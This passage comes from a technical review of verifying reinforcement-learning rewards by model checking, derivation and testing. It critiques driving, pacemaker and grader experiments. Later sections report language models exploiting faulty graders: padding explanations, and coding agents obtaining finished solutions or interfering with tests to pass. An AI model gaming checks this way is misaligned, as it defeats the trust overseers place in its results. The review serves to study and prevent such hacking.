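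The agents also explored at different rates, which weakens the comparison. The two that saw the monitor's state started with 40% random actions and multiplied this rate by 0.99 during training. RMLGym started at 75% and used a factor of 0.999. If the reduction applies once per episode, RMLGym was still choosing about 28% of its actions at random after 1,000 episodes, while the others had practically stopped. Random moves alone would cause many failures in a task that a single wrong letter can end. However, Donnelly and colleagues chose RMLGym's settings because they worked best for it in a search, so less exploration apparently didn't solve its problem. A fairer test would turn off exploration for all three agents before measuring success.

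For a timed automaton, the agent needs the clock values as well as the location. In the stuck-car model, the location Slow covers both a car that has just slowed down and one that will receive the penalty in a tenth of a second. If a stored count has no upper limit, the number of possible states is infinite, and Donnelly and colleagues point out that Q-learning with a table is then no longer guaranteed to converge. An agent trained this way also needs the monitor after training, when it no longer receives rewards, because the monitor's state is one of its inputs.

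Showing the agent the automaton's state helps only if that state is correct, and a single false event can make it wrong for the rest of an episode. If a detector wrongly reports "coffee" in 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report over 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. After such a report, the monitor would reward the robot for arriving at the office without coffee. Parac and colleagues handle unreliable detectors by keeping a probability for each possible state of the automaton. Their method also learns the automaton from experience, and it performed about as well as methods that used hand-designed automata. A designer with a verified reward model could track the same probabilities without changing the model.

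## What the driving experiments show

Mallozzi et al. and Gu each trained a driving agent with a reward function they had checked in UPPAAL, and each compared it with a simpler reward function. The agents with the checked rewards learned at least as fast as those with the simpler ones, but it is hard to tell whether the checking contributed to this.

### The racing trial

Mallozzi and colleagues trained their agents in the TORCS simulator with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), a Google DeepMind algorithm for continuous actions. A Q-table needs a separate entry for every action, and even a coarse division of steering angle and speed gives 2,160 combinations (yanpanlau, 2016, *300 lines of python code to demonstrate DDPG with Keras*). DDPG uses two neural networks instead. The actor maps sensor readings to values for the steering, accelerator and brake. The critic estimates the return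 that follows and corrects its estimates using the rewards, much as Q-learning does. Training then shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimated returns.

The benchmark reward came from the same programmer. DeepMind had used the car's speed along the track as the reward, and some of its agents never learned to drive sensibly. The likely cause, according to yanpanlau, was that they accelerated as hard as they could, hit the edge and ended the episode. The new reward added two penalties:

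R = V cos θ − V |sin θ| − V |p|

V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track, and p is its position across the road, with 0 in the middle and ±1 at the edges. A car driving straight at 100 km/h gets a reward of 100 per step in the middle and 0 at the edge.

Mallozzi and colleagues print this formula without the absolute value around sin θ. In that version, a car pointing 45° to one side at 100 km/h gets a reward of 141, more than it gets for driving straight. Mallozzi and colleagues extended the published code *DDPG Keras Torcs*, which includes the absolute value, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

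The code also sets the reward to −1 for any step with new damage, a rule that the formula omits. A car driving straight at 100 km/h well off the road, at p = 1.5, normally earns −50, so hitting something raises its reward by 49. Checking a property such as "a collision never raises the reward" would expose this bug. If the trial kept the rule, the benchmark contained the kind of mistake that MoVEMo is meant to prevent.

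Each run continued until the agent had learned to drive and completed 20 laps. Mallozzi and colleagues report averages over 100 runs:

| | Benchmark, no opponents | MoVEMo, no opponents | Benchmark, with opponents | MoVEMo, with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes | 302.8 | 146.2 | 1,312.7 | 925.7 |
| In the centre of the road | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
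| Stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

Without opponents, MoVEMo's reward cut the time by 38% and the number of episodes by 52%. These are large differences. Completing 20 laps is a reasonable test of driving, and it doesn't depend on either reward.

With opponents, the runs using MoVEMo's reward had 29% fewer episodes than the benchmark runs but took only 8% less time. The average episode lasted about 47 seconds with MoVEMo's reward and 36 seconds with the benchmark. An episode ends when the car turns perpendicular to the track, so it can last longer because the car is driving better or because it is stuck against a barrier. If the percentages for being stuck are shares of the total time, MoVEMo's cars spent about 4.5 hours stuck and the benchmark's about 3.9, even though only MoVEMo's reward penalises being stuck. Mallozzi and colleagues acknowledge that their agent did less well against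 opponents and think the reward could be improved.

Time spent in the centre is weaker evidence. MoVEMo's reward includes an automaton for keeping the car there, so a high percentage mainly shows that the agent learned the behaviour it was rewarded for. The benchmark also penalises distance from the middle, but it rewards speed without an upper limit, whereas MoVEMo sets a target of 100 km/h. The centre is also not always the best place for a racing car. In an update to the 2016 post, yanpanlau reports that an agent can learn to find the apexes of bends, the points where a fast line touches the inside of the track, without a reward for staying in the middle. Lap times and collisions per lap would have been better measures, but Mallozzi and colleagues give neither.

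Mallozzi and colleagues also report the averages without any measure of spread, so a few very long runs could account for much of the difference between two averages. They don't say whether any runs failed to reach 20 laps, or how they treated such runs, which would have no finishing time to include.

### How Gu's safety shield works

Gu varied both the reward and whether the agent had a safety shield, which lists the safe actions for each state of the model.

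UPPAAL computes the shield by treating the driving task as a game. Gu and colleagues distinguish the transitions that the car controls from those that it doesn't, such as the movements of other vehicles. An action is safe only if the car can still avoid every collision and stay on the road afterwards, whatever the other vehicles in the model do. Suppose a car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate as it approaches a junction. Accelerating may not cause a collision immediately but may make one unavoidable several steps later, even with full braking. In that case, the shield excludes accelerating.

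The shield allows every safe action, including useless ones. A car turning left could wait at the junction until just before the time limit. The agent therefore still has to learn from the reward to reach its destination. The guarantee applies only to the model, in which moving obstacles usually follow fixed paths, and it depends on the sensor-error check described earlier.

### The intersection trial

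Gu used the same left turn as in the accuracy tests, and the agents learned by Q-learning inside UPPAAL. Gu compared the three-goal reward automaton with the plain reward function. Both ran with and without the shield, on a MacBook Pro with an M2 Pro chip:

| Reward | Computing the shield | Learning | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, with shield | 34.8 s | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Plain function, with shield | 34.8 s | 16.0 s | 20 |
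| Automaton, no shield | none | 15.1 s | 20 |
| Plain function, no shield | none | 310.8 s | 500 |

The choice of reward made almost no difference when the agent had a shield. Without the shield, learning with the plain function took about 20 times as long. Gu explains that this agent had no shield to narrow its search and that the plain function guided it less efficiently than the automaton did.

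Nearly all the extra time came from the number of episodes, since an episode took 0.76 seconds with the automaton and 0.62 with the plain function. The result depends on whether the second agent needed 500 episodes. Gu doesn't explain how the numbers 20 and 500 were chosen, and both look like settings rather than measurements. The comparison also doesn't include repeated runs with different random choices, which matter a great deal when an agent learns from only 20 episodes.

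The two rewards may also have given the learner different amounts of information. According to UPPAAL's documentation, the learning query optimises the expected value of an expression up to a time limit or a stopping condition. The automaton's variables are running totals, so their final values reflect the whole trip, while the plain function describes only the current moment. Unless Gu's model added up the plain function's values during the trip, the agent may have received feedback only about the end of each trip. In that case, a running total of the same function might have removed much of the difference.

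The shielded and unshielded runs also differed in their stopping condition. Gu's learning query stops at the destination when the shield is used and at the time limit when it isn't. Stopping at the destination can make the automaton's reward favour slower trips. During normal driving, each of its three totals rises by 1 per unit of time, so a car that arrives after 10 units earns 30, while one that makes slow but steady progress and arrives after 20 earns 60. None of Gu's four reward queries would detect this fault because they don't compare whole episodes.

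### What the checks cost

Gu reports that the two path-existence checks together took less than 3 seconds and the reward queries less than 20. This is much shorter than the 310.8 seconds of learning for the plain function without a shield, but longer than the 15.1 seconds for the automaton. Checking saves computing time only if training is long or a bug would force the designer to repeat it.

With the plain reward function, the shield reduced the total time from 310.8 to 50.8 seconds. With the automaton, it increased the total from 15.1 to 49.9 seconds, but also provided a safety guarantee that the reward alone can't give.

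These figures cover only computer time. The designer also has to learn UPPAAL, draw the automata, model the signals and write the properties, which could easily take days. Neither trial measured how long this work takes, and Mallozzi and colleagues don't report how long their checks ran.

### The weights of the plain function

At the destination, Gu's plain function can put progress ahead of safety:

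rf = 10·safe + (5 + 100·goal)·prog + comf

A car that hits an obstacle there while making progress can earn 106, but a safe car waiting comfortably nearby earns only 11. Everywhere else, safety outweighs the other two goals.

The smallest fix is to give the bonus only to safe cars, by replacing 100·goal with 100·goal·safe. An unsafe car then receives a reward of at most 6 anywhere, while a safe car receives at least 10. Raising the safety weight to 107 would also put safety first, but ordinary progress, worth 5, would then be a very small part of the reward.

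The function never gives a negative reward, so with either repair it would still fail a property that requires negative rewards for unsafe driving. The requirement has to compare safe and unsafe situations instead. A shield against collisions makes the original weights less dangerous, but the agent that trained for 500 episodes had no shield.

### Why the trials don't isolate the benefit of checking

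Mallozzi and colleagues compared their five-goal reward with a three-term formula, so their experiments don't isolate the benefit of checking. That would require comparing the same reward design with and without the check. The extra goals could explain the faster learning even if UPPAAL had found no problems. The researchers attribute the improvement to "more complex and robust reward functions", which fits this explanation.

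Gu's comparison has the opposite problem, because the checks helped shape both rewards. The plain function doesn't represent what a designer would write without a model checker, so the difference between 15.1 and 310.8 seconds doesn't measure the benefit of using one. It may show that the automaton is a better form of reward for this learner, but the possible differences in feedback make even that uncertain.

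The best evidence for checking is the researchers' own accounts. Mallozzi and colleagues write that checking helped them fix bugs, and Gu writes that the queries exposed weights that broke the order of priorities. They were in a good position to know, and Gu's account is more credible because it names a specific mistake. But neither paper counts the bugs or shows that ordinary tests would have missed them. Gu also believes that designing the plain function without the automaton would have taken much longer, but didn't time the work or have anyone try designing it that way.

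Later work doesn't appear to have settled the question. WiseML's experiments tested blocking actions and changing rewards during training, not checking a reward beforehand. Mallozzi's doctoral thesis, *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, places reward verification in a wider programme that includes run-time monitoring and the automatic synthesis of correct policies. Searches for the methods by name found no replication of either driving trial, though one could exist under another name.

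### A trial that would isolate it

A better trial would start with a reward that reliably trains good drivers. The organisers would make copies and plant one bug in each, such as a reversed sign, a missing clock reset or a collision penalty that is too small to outweigh a long wait. They would leave some copies unchanged to count false alarms. Designers would receive the same written requirements and the same number of hours, and the organisers would assign them at random to three groups:

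- The first group uses ordinary tests and code review.
- The second also writes the automata and properties but can't run the model checker.
- The third does the same work with the model checker.

The second group is needed because just writing a model can reveal mistakes. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) argues that creating a formal model encourages people to explore the problem, even if they can't use the model for verification. Any advantage of the third group over the second would then come from the tool.

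The organisers would record the bugs found, the false alarms, the hours spent and any new bugs the repairs introduced. If designers found half the bugs without the checker and three quarters with it, a trial with one bug per designer would need about 58 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Giving each designer several bugs would reduce that number.

But finding more bugs doesn't guarantee better driving. Zhang's leaky coding tests gave a lot of undeserved reward but barely affected the trained models. The organisers should therefore train several agents with each repaired reward, using the same algorithm, sensor inputs and time limit. They could then compare completed laps, lap times and collisions per kilometre on tracks the agents hadn't seen. Unfinished runs would count as failures instead of being left out of the average.

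*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies some of these ideas to a different kind of reward, given by verifiers, which are programs that reward a language model for answers they accept as correct. The experiments added realistic bugs to verifiers for mathematics, code and structured calls to software tools, and judged correctness separately from the reward. Simple search and small-scale reinforcement learning both exploited the bugs to earn high rewards for wrong answers. The paper recommends testing verifiers before training by running them on many generated inputs, a method called fuzzing.

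A similar experiment with driving rewards could begin without recruiting any designers. A program would plant bugs in copies of a reward function, UPPAAL would check each copy against a fixed set of properties, and an agent would train with every copy, including those that failed the check. The experiment would measure what fraction of the bugs that made driving worse were caught by the check.

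## When to derive or test a reward instead of model checking it

A model checker compares a reward with requirements that the designer wrote separately. Sometimes a program can derive the reward from the requirements, which leaves no separately written reward to check. Other rewards are too large to model check. For example, a grader that scores a language model's code reads inputs far too varied for a small automaton to represent, so the designer has to test it instead.

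### From a formula to a reward machine

*LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) describes a translation that starts from pairs (r : φ). The agent receives the reward r at every step where its history so far satisfies the formula φ. The formulas can be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes one run at a time instead of a tree of possible runs. In LTL, G means "at every step" and F means "at some step".

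Their example is a coffee delivery like the one described earlier, except that the robot must not step on any decorations. The reward is 1, and the formula has three parts:

- G ¬decoration: the robot never steps on a decoration.
- F (coffee ∧ F office): it gets the coffee and then reaches the office.
- Once the robot has the coffee, it is at the office only at the last step of the history.

A standard algorithm turns the formula into a deterministic finite automaton. This automaton reads the history one step at a time and is in an accepting state exactly when the history so far satisfies the formula. The translation then adds the rewards: every transition into an accepting state earns r, and every other transition earns 0. For the coffee robot, this gives a small reward machine:

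| From | Event | To | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | coffee | Carrying | 0 |
| Carrying | office | Delivered | 1 |
| Start or Carrying | decoration | Failed | 0 |

All other steps earn 0, including every step after a delivery or a failure.

Without the third part of the formula, the history would still satisfy the other two parts after a delivery, so the robot would receive 1 at every later step as long as it avoided the decorations. At γ = 0.9, a delivery would be worth 10 instead of 1. The cleaning robot's faulty code also kept giving an old reward, but here the error would be in the formula, not in its translation.

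Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine and the pairs give the same reward for every history. Deriving the machine from the pairs therefore avoids mistakes people make when drawing an automaton by hand, such as leaving out an edge or reversing a comparison. But the proof doesn't cover how events are detected. Ordinary code decides from the robot's position whether "coffee" has occurred, and if that code checks for the wrong square, the machine rewards a trip to the wrong place.

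The machine can also become too large. With several pairs, it runs one automaton per formula in parallel and adds up their rewards, so combining three automata with ten states each may require a machine with 1,000 states. The size of a single automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula in the worst case, although Camacho and colleagues write that existing translation tools work well in practice.

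### Sparse rewards

The coffee robot earns nothing until it delivers the coffee, so an untrained robot may wander for a long time without any sign that it is getting closer. The reward is also 0 for every failure, whether the robot tramples the decorations or never finds the coffee. If the way to the office is blocked, the robot loses nothing by trampling the decorations. A designer who wants to discourage this has to add a pair with a negative reward for standing on a decoration.

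Camacho and colleagues reduce the first problem with potential-based shaping, which they compute from the machine itself. They treat each transition as an action the agent could choose freely and calculate the best return from each state. At γ = 0.9, this is 0.9 in Start, 1 in Carrying and 0 in the other two states. The potential is minus this value, which gives the following rewards:

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward |
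|---|---|---|
| Stay in Start | 0 | 0.09 |
| Fetch the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Step on a decoration from Start | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay in Carrying | 0 | 0.1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 1 |

The robot gets more for stepping on a decoration than for fetching the coffee. Camacho and colleagues note that the decoration reward is positive but that the robot can earn nothing afterwards. Staying in Start forever is also worth 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, so the shaping doesn't favour the decoration over doing nothing. The best policy is still to deliver the coffee, but a step-level check on the combined reward would fail.

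Over 30 runs in each of three environments, shaping clearly sped up learning in the two grid worlds but made no difference in the third environment, where the agent moved continuously and used a neural network.

### Timed rules for a pacemaker

The coffee formula specifies the order of events but not the time between them, and a pacemaker needs both. *From Text to Life* (Komp, 2024), a doctoral thesis, studies a simple kind of pacemaker that senses one chamber of the heart and stimulates it if no natural beat comes within a fixed interval. After each beat, the pacemaker ignores signals for a short refractory period.

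Komp wrote these rules by hand in Duration Calculus, a logic for consecutive stretches of time and their lengths. The rule for pacing joins three stretches with the symbol ⌢. VS stands for a sensed beat, VP for a pace from the device and lrl for the length of the interval. Slightly simplified, the thesis prints

(VS ∨ VP) ⌢ (¬VS ∨ ¬VP, for lrl) ⌢ VP

The middle stretch should contain neither a beat nor a pace, so the two conditions should be joined by "and" (∧). The formula uses "or", which excludes only a beat and a pace at the same moment, so a natural beat halfway through wouldn't restart the interval. Komp uses the formula to illustrate the translation, and the "or" may be a misprint, but a translator would still reproduce it.

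Two existing tools then converted the rules into an automaton, which Komp used as the reward machine. The conversion turns time into a chain of states, one for each clock tick. An agent using Q-learning trained with a simulated heart that beat at random times. For every setting, a model checker confirmed that some policy could satisfy the rules with probability 1. The learner did so in four of the five:

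| Refractory period and pacing interval (ticks) | Combined states | Episodes | Learner's probability of satisfying the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 120 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 8 | 270 | 100,000 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 10 | 884 | 250,000 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 14 | 2,882 | 5,000,000 | 1.00 |
| 6 and 16 | 4,360 | 10,000,000 | 0.00 |

The last row shows a failure of learning, since a perfect policy existed under the same reward. At 60 beats per minute, with 16 ticks per interval, each tick lasts 62.5 milliseconds, and a finer clock would add more states. UPPAAL's real-valued clocks avoid this growth in states during a check, but a Q-table still needs a separate entry for each clock value.

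Komp's other experiment used a frozen lake, a grid on which the agent often slips sideways. The agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap, and one set of rules also banned taking the same action twice in a row, except waiting. Under those rules, an agent that slipped onto a square between two traps waited there forever, because any move risked a trap. Komp noticed this in the trained policies and banned consecutive waits as well, which ended the behaviour. The reward machine had followed the original rules correctly, so checking it against them would not have revealed the problem.

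A time limit of 60 units made the smallest grid much harder. The number of combined states rose from 877 to 138,286, and after 75 million episodes the agent satisfied the rules with a probability of 0.313, compared with a maximum possible probability of 0.388.

Komp also wrote rules for a dual-chamber pacemaker. A single automaton for all of them would have been too large, so Komp tested a separate automaton for each formula on hand-made sequences of beats. One test revealed that a refractory timer failed to restart after an early beat, the same kind of missing reset as in the stuck-car example. The translation had succeeded without revealing this error. Komp left it in place because it didn't affect the study of the simple pacemaker.

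### Rewards that measure how well a formula holds

A different form of derivation produces a reward at every step. *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications* (Singh and Saha, 2025) uses signal temporal logic, in which each condition has a margin. If a hopping robot must keep its height above 0.7, the margin is 0.2 at a height of 0.9 and −0.1 at a height of 0.6.

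The usual margin for "A and B and C" is the smallest of the three. It is negative exactly when one of the conditions fails, a property called soundness. But the robot then gets no credit for improving anything except its worst condition. Singh and Saha replace the minimum with

[ρ₁ + … + ρₙ − δ · erf(μδ)] / n

where the ρᵢ are the margins, δ is the difference between the largest and the smallest, erf is a smooth function that rises from 0 towards 1, and μ controls the penalty for uneven margins. They calculate the first two rows below, with μ = 0.3. The other rows apply the same formula to new cases:

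| Margins | Minimum | Singh and Saha's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 1, 1, 4 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| −0.05, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

Raising the best margin from 3 to 4 lowers the reward, because the penalty for unevenness grows faster than the sum. If that margin measures progress, the robot can lose reward by moving ahead faster. The reward in the last row is positive even though one condition fails, and it is higher than in the row above, where all three hold.

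Singh and Saha accept that their formula isn't sound. They cite a proof that no such formula can be sound and smooth and also return the common value when all margins are equal. They argue that soundness doesn't matter for a reward, since a strict specification and a relaxed one can lead to the same behaviour even if the strict one always scores below zero. This is a good response to complaints about where zero lies, but it doesn't resolve the last two rows, where the ranking is wrong. In their experiments with simulated robots, agents trained with the new formula did better than those trained with four alternatives, so giving up soundness may often be worthwhile. A designer who needs safety to come first should still check the derived formula against that requirement, as she would a formula written by hand.

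### Reward machines drafted by language models

Komp wrote the pacemaker rules by hand, which takes time and skill. ARM-FM, a 2025 method, uses a language model to draft the reward machine from a plain-language description and a critic model to review the draft.

Suppose the draft for the coffee robot includes the edge from Start to Failed but lacks the one from Carrying to Failed. The robot can then walk over the decorations with the coffee and still earn 1 at the office. A critic may notice this, but it doesn't follow every path through the draft, and it may misread the description in the same way the drafter did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, cites one in which nine leading models used as judges provided about as much independent information as two. That figure comes from grading answers, not reviewing automata, but it is a reason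 not to count approvals from several critics as independent checks.

A reward machine with four states is easy to check exhaustively. If a flag `trod` becomes true when the robot first steps on a decoration, the query

`A[] trod imply reward <= 0`

fails on the faulty draft and returns the run with the illegal delivery. The language model can therefore do the drafting while the model checker does the reviewing. A person should still write or at least review the property, since the language model may have misread the task.

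### Graders for language models

Model checking doesn't work for a grader that judges free text or code, because a model of the grader would need a separate state for every text the grader treats differently. For code, Rice's theorem, which the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) cites, also implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes what it should.

Testing has to concentrate on the errors that harm training, and the error rate is not a reliable measure of that harm. Gupta and Joshi report that a model still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark when 40% of the questions had their rewards flipped, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. In another study, a grader accepted wrong answers whenever they contained a certain word, and the model's success rate ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Training easily reinforces a wrong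 answer that earns the reward every time, while random errors give the model nothing consistent to learn.

Fuzzing searches for such answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* starts from tasks with known solutions and generates wrong answers of several kinds. It runs each through a faulty grader and a stricter one, and records every case that only the faulty grader accepts. The averages over ten runs were:

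| Type of grader | Wrong answers per run | Accepted by the faulty grader | Accepted by the strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Calls to software tools | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

Adding the stricter rules one at a time showed which repairs mattered. For mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the accepted wrong answers from 100 to 28 out of 120. A rule against contradictory answers then changed nothing, and a tighter comparison of numbers removed the remaining 28. For code, the count reached zero before the timeout was added. A rule that had no effect may be redundant, or the tests may never have exercised it, as with a planted fault that no property detects.

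The paper also reports results for existing open-source graders on some of the same cases. One failed to parse any of 80 wrong tool calls and so accepted none of them, which looks like a perfect score but is the testing equivalent of a vacuous pass. A report of accepted wrong answers should therefore also state how many of them the grader could parse.

A simple learner trained on the faulty mathematics grader ended with an average reward of 0.97 while only 17% of its answers were correct. The learner chose from fixed templates, however, and the experiments didn't train a language model.

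### What leaky tests did to training

Zhang compared weak and stronger tests, and preregistered the main questions and the criteria for answering them. Both arms used the same 250 tasks, computing budget and five random seeds.

The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 percentage points but made almost no difference to ability on new tasks. The upper confidence bound on the difference in ability was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a harmless effect. On the 77 tasks that the inspection before training had flagged as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Two other model families showed the same pattern during training.

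Zhang argues that the weak tests failed to correct errors the models already made, and that the models didn't learn to exploit the tests. The untrained models wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and the share of undeserved rewards didn't grow during training.

The stronger tests were also flawed. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs in the main experiment that had failed the stronger tests. Some were correct programs that a defective test had rejected, and others had failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs. As Zhang identified more of these cases, the share of programs counted as definitely wrong fell from 68.84% to 47.57%. A team that adds tests to repair a grader should inspect a sample of the answers the new tests reject.

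### Graders with a computable right answer

Sometimes the correct grade can be calculated for every case. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used gates, programs that allow or block a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have 124,416 combinations, few enough for a program to go through them all and work out which features determined each decision.

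A language model then had to explain the gates' decisions. The exact reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a true reason that the explanation covers). If three features matter and the model cites eight, including those three, its recall is 1 and its precision is 3/8, which gives a combined score of 0.55. A grader that measures only recall gives this explanation a score of 1, the same as an explanation that cites just the three.

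Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of deliberately degraded grader. Before training, they measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps and scored it with the exact reward. It started at 0.731:

| Grader used in training | Selection error before training | True score after training |
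|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Whether the decision is right, ignoring the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs. With the graders in the second and third rows, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The last grader soon gave every answer the same reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

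Frequent errors in the reward did not always harm training. Arunkumar and colleagues also calculated rewards from a gate with one rule missing. Removing the most important rule changed the decision in 10.11% of all cases but produced a selection error of only 0.042, so the rewards still ranked most explanations correctly. Models trained with a missing rule ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as good as those trained on the exact reward.

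In ten runs on a second implementation, the grader that tested only whether the cited features suffice lowered the true score every time, by 0.017 to 0.096. The drop clearly exceeded measurement error in only seven of those runs, and it was always less than half the 0.218 drop in the original runs. Inspecting graders before training therefore predicts which ones are dangerous better than it predicts how much harm they will do.

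These results are consistent with Zhang's. Any model can easily learn to pad an explanation by citing one more feature. The wrong programs in Zhang's study differed from task to task and received no more reward than correct ones, so training had no single habit to strengthen. When a test finds a fault in a grader, the team should ask how easily the model could produce the faulty answer on every task.

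### What testing can't rule out

Finding one wrong answer that the grader accepts proves the grader is faulty, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is sound. Zhang's inspection found no wrong programs that passed the weak tests in three tasks where, during training, more than half the rewarded programs failed the stronger tests. At most four of the 16 programs sampled for each task had passed the weak tests, and even when all four are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 60%.

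Testing a larger sample gives a tighter estimate of a grader's error rate but can't rule out errors. If a grader correctly rejects 3,000 random wrong answers, it could still accept up to about one in 1,000. At that rate, a training run that samples a million wrong answers would reward about 1,000 of them. Training also shifts the model towards whatever earned a reward, so a fault that is rare in a random sample can become common. Gupta and Joshi warn that inspecting a fixed set of answers may understate the danger for this reason, although they add that nobody has measured the effect directly during training.

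*The Verification Horizon* claims that no fixed reward can stay effective as the model improves. The Qwen Team found that some coding agents passed tests by obtaining finished solutions or interfering with the tests. After the team filtered out badly matched tasks and tests and began monitoring the agents' behaviour, solutions that used these shortcuts fell from 28.57% to 0.56% on three benchmarks, while solutions without them rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures support repeated testing during training, but they come from one company's models and can't establish the paper's claim about all fixed rewards.

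The claim is also too broad for a small reward function. If a model checker has shown that a reading above 20 always earns a negative reward, a more capable agent can't find an exception among the inputs the check covered, though it could still exploit a gap in the requirements or tamper with the sensor. Testing a grader doesn't guarantee that it meets even the requirements someone thought of, so a team should test it again whenever the model being trained has changed substantially.

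### Parts of a grader that are small enough to verify

Most graders combine a judgement that is hard to verify with a few simpler parts. The easiest part to isolate is the rule that combines the scores. Suppose a grader scores a program by the fraction of ten tests it passes and adds 0.2 if it follows the required format. A program that fails one test but has the right format gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is higher than the 1.0 for a program that passes every test but has the wrong format.

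If a working program should always earn a higher reward than a broken one, this is a bug. There are only 11 × 2 = 22 possible results, which form 484 ordered pairs, so a short loop can check the requirement on every pair without UPPAAL. Giving the format bonus only to programs that pass every test fixes the bug.

Format rules are often written as regular expressions, which Camacho and colleagues list among the notations that translate into finite automata. A tool can combine the automaton for the format with one that accepts any text containing two final answers. It will either produce a text that both accept or prove that none exists. This works for ordinary regular expressions, but some programming languages add features that no finite automaton can represent.

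Timeouts are a natural use for timed automata. Suppose a grader stops waiting for a program after ten seconds and sets the reward to 0, but the tests keep running in the background. If they report a pass at 10.2 seconds, the grader may overwrite the 0 with 1. An ordinary test would show this only if the message happened to arrive at the wrong moment. A model with free arrival times covers every moment, and two queries are enough:

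`A[] timed_out imply reward == 0`

`E<> reward == 1`

The first finds the late overwrite, and the second makes sure the grader in the model can still reward a program that finishes on time.

In unusual cases, even the judgement has few enough possible inputs to check them all. For Arunkumar and colleagues' gates, each of the 124,416 requests allows 1,024 different sets of cited features, or about 127 million combinations in all. A program could check every combination to confirm that adding an irrelevant feature to a partly correct explanation always lowers the score. The recall-only grader would fail this check. The check would not cover the code that reads the features from the model's text, so that code would still need testing.

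### Choosing a method

The rows of the table below can point to different methods, and many projects need more than one. Model checking suits the stuck car because the logic is short and includes a three-second rule. For the coffee robot, deriving the reward is simpler because the order of events is the whole task. A code grader needs testing, with separate proofs for its score rule and its timeout. If a missed bug would be as serious as one in a pacemaker, the designer should derive the reward from reviewed rules, check the resulting machine against properties that someone else has written, and then test the program that issues the rewards.

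| | Model check the reward | Derive it from a specification | Test the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the reward logic | A few small automata with whole-number variables | A few short formulas, since the machine's size can multiply with each one | Any size, including graders of text and code |
| Role of time | Deadlines and durations, especially with real-valued clocks | The order of events, or durations of a few ticks | Timing matters little, or the tests can control it |
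| Environment model | Signal ranges are enough for single steps, but whole episodes need a model of what actions do | Not needed for the translation, but needed to find out whether any policy can satisfy the formulas | Not needed if the real program and realistic inputs are available |
| Cost of a missed bug | High enough to justify days of modelling | High, with a specification that experts have already reviewed | Low enough to stop, repair the reward and train again |
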